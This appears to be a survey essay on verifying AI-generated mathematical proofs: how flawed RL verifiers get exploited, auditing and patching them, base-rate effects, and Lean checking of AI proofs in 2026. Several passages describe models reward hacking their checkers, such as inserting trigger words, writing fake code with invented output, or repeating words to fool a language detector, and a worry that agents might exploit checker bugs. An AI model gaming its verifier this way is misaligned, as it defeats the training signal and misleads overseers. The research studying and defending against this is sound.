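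If a verifier's errors are random, a generator can raise its reward only by being right more often. But if the verifier accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, using the phrase always earns the reward, while an ordinary attempt at a hard problem might earn it one time in five. Training therefore makes the phrase more common. Once every answer contains it, the verifier's false-positive rate has risen from 1% to 100%.

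Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, produced this effect on arithmetic problems, where they could always compute the right answer. With a perfect checker, their models went from about 20% correct to about 90%. Moderate random errors in the checker delayed this progress but did not change the final accuracy much. Systematic false positives did lasting harm, and the amount of harm depended on which wrong answers they rewarded.

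One flawed checker accepted answers close to the right one. Within about 50 training steps it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the models stopped improving because almost everything earned full reward. A second checker accepted any response containing a particular polite word. The models learned to start with that word and still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but their accuracy levelled off below what they could have reached. A third accepted any response containing the name of a programming language. The models began writing imitation code followed by invented output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero.

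The error rate before training didn't predict these outcomes. The researchers halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the right answer. This lowered the initial error rate, but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to aim too high or too low.

Systematic false negatives were much less harmful, because a model can learn to avoid whatever triggers them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer it classified as English, which at first was nearly all of them. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The other kept answering in English but learned to repeat words, which caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. A checker that rejected everything on a topic would still prevent any learning on that topic.

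Plesner and colleagues used noise that was random in this sense. They drew new noise each time the model saw a problem, and they warn that it doesn't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. A learned verifier's errors are mostly persistent. For example, Kong and colleagues found that their proof verifier tended to make the same mistakes each time it checked a proof.

Two further runs by Plesner and colleagues support this explanation. In these runs, the researchers replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each program would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the generator reached 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean rewards in the same comparison. With a judge of 4 billion parameters, it peaked early at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. That looks like over-optimisation, even though the small judge recognised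 more than 90% of correct results. Both generators still ended well above their starting score of 0.487.

### Auditing a verifier before training

Selection error and exposure can both be measured before reinforcement learning starts. In Arunkumar and colleagues' study, selection error, the direction of the bias, and a short trial run to see how often all rewards would be equal predicted which kind of failure each verifier would cause. The language-model judge's scores had looked too high at the start of training, and the researchers informally expected the model to exploit it. But this audit found that the judge was slightly pessimistic and ranked explanations fairly well, which fits the lack of damage. One prediction narrowly failed, when a verifier expected to reduce quality by at most 0.05 reduced it by 0.065.

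Lyu and colleagues' audit needs samples from the generator as well as tests of the judge. They used 4,000 responses, about 5% of the number in one training run. Before six later runs, each with two planted exploits, they recorded which exploit they expected to appear first and when. They named the right exploit in all six runs and were roughly right about the timing.

To audit a proof verifier, developers could take sound proofs, make worse versions of each (one with a missing case, one with irrelevant steps and one with a false lemma), and count how often the verifier rates the worse version higher. But this only tests for flaws that someone has thought of, and developers probably wouldn't have thought of the exploit in the *Gaia2* experiment.

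Arunkumar and colleagues also recommend choosing a pessimistic verifier over an optimistic one when neither is accurate. OpenAI's code-review team similarly advised that a verifier used for training should catch as many mistakes as possible. The advice may not hold for random errors. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on grade-school mathematics in which random false negatives did more damage than random false positives.

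### Repairing the reward during training

Fixing a flaw after a generator has found it gives mixed results. Froger and colleagues added a check on the style of the agent's messages, and the exploit did not return in their follow-up experiments, though they give no figures. Lyu and colleagues restarted two of their runs with the winning exploit blocked. The generator found another, and exploitation began only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other. A patch may delay exploitation only briefly if the judge has other flaws that the generator can find. The stricter check in Helff and colleagues' experiment worked better, probably because it tested for the property they wanted, a rule that survives renaming, instead of blocking a particular kind of bad answer.

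Where a true checker exists but takes too many resources to run at every step, developers can use it occasionally. Egashira and colleagues alternated a true checker with a flawed one. Using the true checker once every 10 steps mostly solved the problem for flaws that had made the models level off, but the flaw that had caused a collapse required it every second step. In most cases the models kept the exploit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so the flawed checker still accepted almost everything and the true checker provided nearly all the useful training signal.

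Bai and colleagues were more selective with their resource-intensive check, which was to run an experiment. The critic judged each idea 16 times. If at most three verdicts disagreed with the majority, the majority verdict set the reward. Otherwise, the researchers ran the experiment. Only 36% of ideas needed an experiment, so a budget of 10,000 experiments lasted about 110 training steps instead of 40. The 35-billion-parameter generator scored 24.6 on their benchmark, compared with 19.3 when every reward came from an experiment and 18.7 before training. Like DeepSeek's automatic labelling, this rule doesn't catch mistakes that the critic makes consistently.

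The size of the rewards also matters when a checker can confirm only one of two verdicts. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, consider a model that judges whether a program has a bug. It can support "buggy" with an input on which the program fails, but no set of tests can fully establish "correct". Suppose the reward is $b$ for saying "correct", which nobody checks, and $r$ for a confirmed bug, and that the model's bug reports succeed with probability $p$. On a buggy program, looking for the bug pays better on average only if

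$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1.$$

One model had a success rate of 0.735, so with equal rewards the ratio is also 0.735, and training would favour calling every program correct. To prevent this, $r$ must be at least 1.36 times $b$. Very large rewards for confirmed bugs cause the opposite problem. At a ratio of 3, two models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

Bottman and Oblomkov's remedy was to start with a high reward for the checkable verdict and reduce it once the model got better at earning it. They tested this on logic problems, with a final ratio just below 1. When the checkable verdict was correct, the model still gave it at least 67% of the time, compared with at most 47% when it was trained at the lower reward from the start. Training a proof verifier creates the same imbalance, because checking a reported fault is easier than confirming that a proof has none.

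### Retraining the verifier

Retraining a verifier on the generator's latest work should help if the new labels are accurate. Bai and colleagues tested a version of this with a fixed generator, using the critic to choose which ideas to try. After each round of experiments, they updated the critic using the results. One method showed the critic's own model the measured results, had it use them to assess the critic's reasoning, and trained the critic to imitate this better-informed version. This method improved the final solutions in all eight comparisons, across four tasks and two critic sizes. Most gains were between 0.5 and 4 points, and one was 13.

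A simpler method rewarded the critic for each correct prediction and helped in only four of the eight. The researchers suspect that as solutions improved and further progress became rarer, the critic learned to predict failure more often. That can make its predictions more accurate without helping it find the few ideas that work.

None of these comparisons retrained the critic while a generator was being trained against it. Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier game comes closer to this setup. Retraining made its verifiers harder to fool, except when the verifier was as large as the prover. That exception could matter for systems such as DeepSeekMath-V2, in which the same model writes and grades the proofs.

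## Checking proofs of open research problems

Open research problems have no reference solution or marking scheme, so a verifier must judge each attempted proof without either. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tried this in December 2025 on 700 problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open.

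The solutions came from Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think. One part of Aletheia writes a proof, a learned verifier checks it in ordinary language, and a third part revises it. The verifier passed 212 solutions, and human experts could grade 200 of them.

| Human verdict | Solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but answers a misread question | 50 | 25% |
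| Correct and answers the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 200 proofs, 63 were mathematically sound, but 50 of those solved an unintended version of the problem. A short problem statement may leave out a condition that specialists take for granted, and without it the problem can be trivial. A verifier that looks only for faulty steps will accept a sound proof of the unintended version.

Of the last 13, five seemed to be new and eight matched solutions already in the literature. The paper initially reported more new solutions, but within a week the team found that one was a rediscovery. Feng and colleagues suspect that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

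### How the base rate changes what a verdict is worth

Most of the solutions that passed were wrong, which can happen even with a fairly accurate verifier if the base rate, the share of candidates that are right, is low. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidates are right, and a verifier accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. It accepts 45 right solutions and 95 wrong ones, so only 32% of the 140 accepted solutions are right.

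In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate, $t$ the share of right proofs accepted and $f$ the share of wrong proofs accepted, then

$$\text{share of accepted proofs that are right} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

The table applies this to two verifiers that both accept 90% of right proofs.

| Base rate | Accepts 10% of wrong proofs | Accepts 1% of wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% |
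| 20% | 69% | 96% |
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% |

If 5% of proofs are correct, the verifier can accept at most about one in 190 wrong proofs for 90% of the proofs it accepts to be correct. GPT-5, one of the strictest graders on Hard2Verify, accepted about one in 16 flawed solutions.

Requiring several judges to agree helps somewhat. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models grade the 1,000 competition proofs in IMO-GradingBench. Human graders had passed 85.5% of the proofs that all three models accepted. If 30% of all the proofs deserved to pass, which is roughly the share with full marks, then the same panel would be right about only 42% of the proofs it accepted from a set where 5% deserved to pass. The models were also given a correct proof and a marking scheme, which aren't available for an open problem.

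The base rate rises as generators improve, and they improved a great deal during 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced with AI. Three had been retracted by 12 November because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard. That is a much smaller fraction than in the Erdős trial, although it includes only papers in which somebody has found an error.

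### First Proof and step-by-step checking

First Proof, a project organised by research mathematicians, tests AI on research problems whose solutions haven't yet been published, so experts know an answer that a model can't look up. The first round, in February, gave entrants a week to solve ten problems (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia solved six of them.

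The second round, in June, had stricter rules and only four entrants, OpenAI and three academic groups. The organisers paid experts to grade the answers over two days at Harvard, whereas reviewing a typical proof takes half a year or more. A proof passed if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). A few answers were borderline, so the best score was "six or seven" out of ten. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gives it as six.

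ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five of the problems. The winning system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, used the same model but let it consult a "council" that included Claude and Gemini when it got stuck. It solved one to three more problems, which suggests that advice from other companies' models is useful, though the council also cost more to run. The entrants still produced a lot of worthless output that the experts had to sift through.

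*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, the small test of step-by-step checking discussed earlier, used proofs from the first round. Two flawed proofs were caught only by the step-by-step method, and both made false mathematics look rigorous on topics the model didn't know well. Open problems are likely to involve unfamiliar mathematics, so this kind of failure matters more for them than for competition problems.

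In the step-by-step method, the model can mark a step as flawed only if it identifies a specific false statement or invalid inference, and it must then re-examine that objection. The method rejects the proof after five attempts in a row without progress. A rejection can therefore mean that the model failed to confirm the proof, rather than that it found an error.

The method rejected all ten flawed proofs, but ten are too few to tell whether it would work when most of the proofs it checks are wrong. A verifier that accepts 26% of wrong proofs would still have about a 5% chance of rejecting all ten. If such a verifier also accepted valid proofs at the observed rate of 8 in 11, and only 5% of the proofs it checked were correct, about 13% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. To show with similar confidence that the method accepts fewer than one in 190 wrong proofs, researchers would need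 to test it on nearly 600 proofs that experts had confirmed were flawed, and it would have to reject them all.

### Having Lean check the proof

In 2026, a number theory journal rejected a paper by Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, that claimed to prove that no 3-by-3 magic square has nine different square numbers as its entries. The reviewer didn't look for a mistake, and based the rejection on the fact that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain one. The reviewer also suggested formalising the argument in Lean with AI coding agents. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), Fukui describes following this advice.

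Lean verified large parts of the argument, but one step failed. The manuscript showed that a certain polynomial was not a perfect square, then assumed that its values could never be perfect squares. This inference fails for $t^2 + 1$, which is not the square of a polynomial but equals 1, a perfect square, at $t = 0$. To write the proof in Lean, Fukui had to state the missing claim separately, and the sixty-page manuscript contained no proof of it.

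Lean almost never accepts an invalid formal proof, so a proof it accepts is very likely valid even if a model submitted thousands of bad attempts before it. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes the resulting division of labour, in which people check the short, readable statement of a result and a program checks the long proof.

In autumn 2026, this approach was applied to AI-written proofs of some of the best-known problems in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean with a four-page note. Early reports said a written-out version would run to 250,000 pages. Alpöge later called that figure a joke, and the real length is about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human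 Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written programs had checked the exported proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes one of these checks, in which a second checker went through the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the final theorems depend on. It would be very hard for a learned verifier to match this reliability, because even if it misjudged only one item in a million, at random, it would have about a 77% chance of making at least one mistake.

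Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs came with Lean versions.

Formal checking can also settle doubts about old proofs. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its human proof, by many authors, fills about 15,000 pages, and Fukui notes that no referee read all of it. In October, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of AI agents had formalised the proof in 24 days. The agents found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

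### What a formal check leaves open

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its axioms and definitions. But the survey *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the statement may still not match the intended problem and that the result may not be new.

Buzzard's example is a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers when $n$ is at least 3. The natural numbers in Lean include 0, so $a = b = c = 0$ is a counterexample. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a theorem too easy would be more dangerous, since Lean would accept the proof. That kind of mistake is the formal equivalent of the misread questions in the Erdős trial.

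The statement of the Riemann hypothesis had been in Mathlib, Lean's main library, long before the proof, and experts had examined it carefully. Fukui recounts that an early version depended on the value Lean assigns to the zeta function at 1, where the function is undefined. If that value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a trivial reason. It turned out to be about −0.98, and the current statement excludes that point.

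Axiom's theorem has had less scrutiny. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the classification's exceptional cases. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are correct is that Axiom's code proves the statement. That is reasonable, because a wrong definition would often make the classification false and so impossible to prove. But the evidence is indirect, and a person could check the definitions directly.

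Sometimes the formal statement is a different theorem from the paper's. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

The checking software can be wrong too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike in bugs found in 2026 in Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check, and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hadn't seen an agent do this without being asked to, but he still wrote a new checker and proved it correct, and the community used it on the Riemann proof. Using multiple independent checkers also makes it unlikely that a bug in one would go unnoticed.

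The resources needed to write and check formal proofs are a more practical limit. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of RAM. In September, a post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) speculated that few theorems in theoretical computer science were in Lean because the field had a very large "de Bruijn factor", the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human one. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP arrived less than three months later, so AI seems to be reducing this obstacle quickly. The first version of a proof may also be much longer than necessary. Five days after Alpöge's release, a rewritten version proved the same theorems in 112,827 lines, about 150 times fewer.

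Outside mathematics, there is often no formal statement to prove. Fukui points out that in medicine and the social sciences, correctness depends on data and measurements as well as on the argument. Some software can be specified precisely enough for formal proof. *Asking the Right Question* mentions that Amazon's cloud division uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for access rules. But nobody can write a formal statement that a short story is moving or that medical advice suits a particular patient.

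### Objections from mathematicians

Many mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, not just whether it is. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain" well enough to regenerate the result from the idea. By this standard, nobody understood the Riemann proof when Lean accepted it. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it.

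Fukui calls this an "understanding debt" and argues that it matters because nobody can apply a method to another problem until somebody understands why it works. Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide within two days, but it relies on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

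The reply is that certainty is valuable even before anyone understands the proof. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says he most values consistency and reliability in mathematics. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, and after years of work the referees were reportedly only "99% certain" that it was correct. He and his collaborators then formalised it, finishing in 2014. Mathematicians studying the Riemann proof likewise don't have to worry that they will find a fatal gap after years of effort.

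The objection about understanding is persuasive as an account of what mathematics is for, but it doesn't favour learned verifiers over Lean. A model's verdict that a 60,000-page proof is correct wouldn't explain the proof either, and it would leave more doubt than a Lean check would about whether the theorem is true.

A second objection is to formalising mathematics too quickly. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are sympathetic to the goal and generally optimistic about AI's part in it, but they object to pursuing it as fast as possible. They think this would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage. A subtly wrong definition, for example, could cause such damage if thousands of results depend on it, because Lean can accept every proof even when the library no longer describes the mathematics it is supposed to.

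### What remains for learned verifiers in mathematics

A verifier that is too unreliable to confirm a proof can still select which proofs to try formalising. In the earlier example, formalising all 1,000 candidates would take 20 attempts per correct proof. Formalising only the 140 that the verifier accepted would take about three, but would miss five of the 50 correct proofs. The verifier's false positives would waste some computing time, but Lean would prevent them from being accepted as theorems.

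Ju and colleagues built a system that writes and formalizes proofs. One agent, Rethlas, writes a proof in ordinary language, and a language-model verifier checks it and returns objections until the proof passes. The verifier also looks up the cited theorems to confirm that they exist and apply, and it checks whether any unused assumption indicates that part of the argument is missing. A second agent, Archon, then translates the proof into Lean. The system resolved a question in commutative algebra that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014, with essentially no human involvement. Archon had to fill gaps in both the prose proof and its references, so the verifier had passed a proof that was incomplete but good enough to guide the formalization.

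Learned critics are also useful for prose proofs that nobody has formalised. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo that claimed to prove the same hypothesis without AI. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems within hours. An expert can check a reported fault much faster than a 940-page proof, so a critic can be helpful even if many of its reports are wrong.

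Another task is to check whether formal statements match the problems they are supposed to express. FormalAlign trains a model to score how well the two match. Its scores could reduce human review, but they can't prove that the meanings agree. The base rate matters again, because most of the statements may be correct. A model that flags suspicious ones would then raise many false alarms, though each would take less time to check than a full proof.

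Learned verifiers can also judge the quality of proofs that Lean has already accepted. A valid formal proof may be clumsy or duplicate something already in Mathlib. Human reviewers currently decide which contributions enter the library, and AI-written code is adding to their workload. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tested whether language models could share this work. The judge can search Mathlib, and it scores each piece of Lean code from 1 to 10 on its use of existing results, use of Lean's automation, clarity of organisation, statement of the result, and adherence to Mathlib's conventions.

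The test used 218 pairs, each with the first version of a contribution and the revised version that Mathlib accepted. Six models acted as judges, scoring each version without being told that the other existed. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the accepted version a higher score 80.8% of the time, and the weakest judge did so 63.5% of the time. In one pair, the first version proved a fact that Mathlib already contained, and the accepted version replaced the proof with a single line. All six judges marked the first version down in every run. Claude Sonnet 5 had helped to select the pairs by looking for significant differences between versions, which may have given it an advantage.

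Rerunning a judge on the same code reversed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts. If a judge were right 70% of the time and made errors at random, two runs would disagree 42% of the time, so much of the inconsistency could be random noise. Averaging several runs should reduce that noise, but it helps little with proof graders that keep making the same mistakes.

Caldwell suggests using these scores as a reward for training models to write better Lean proofs. A generator could learn to exploit the judge, for example by imitating Mathlib's style without making a proof more useful. But if every proof also had to pass Lean's checker, and the generator couldn't change the statement being proved, the exploit would lower the quality of the proofs without making any of them invalid.
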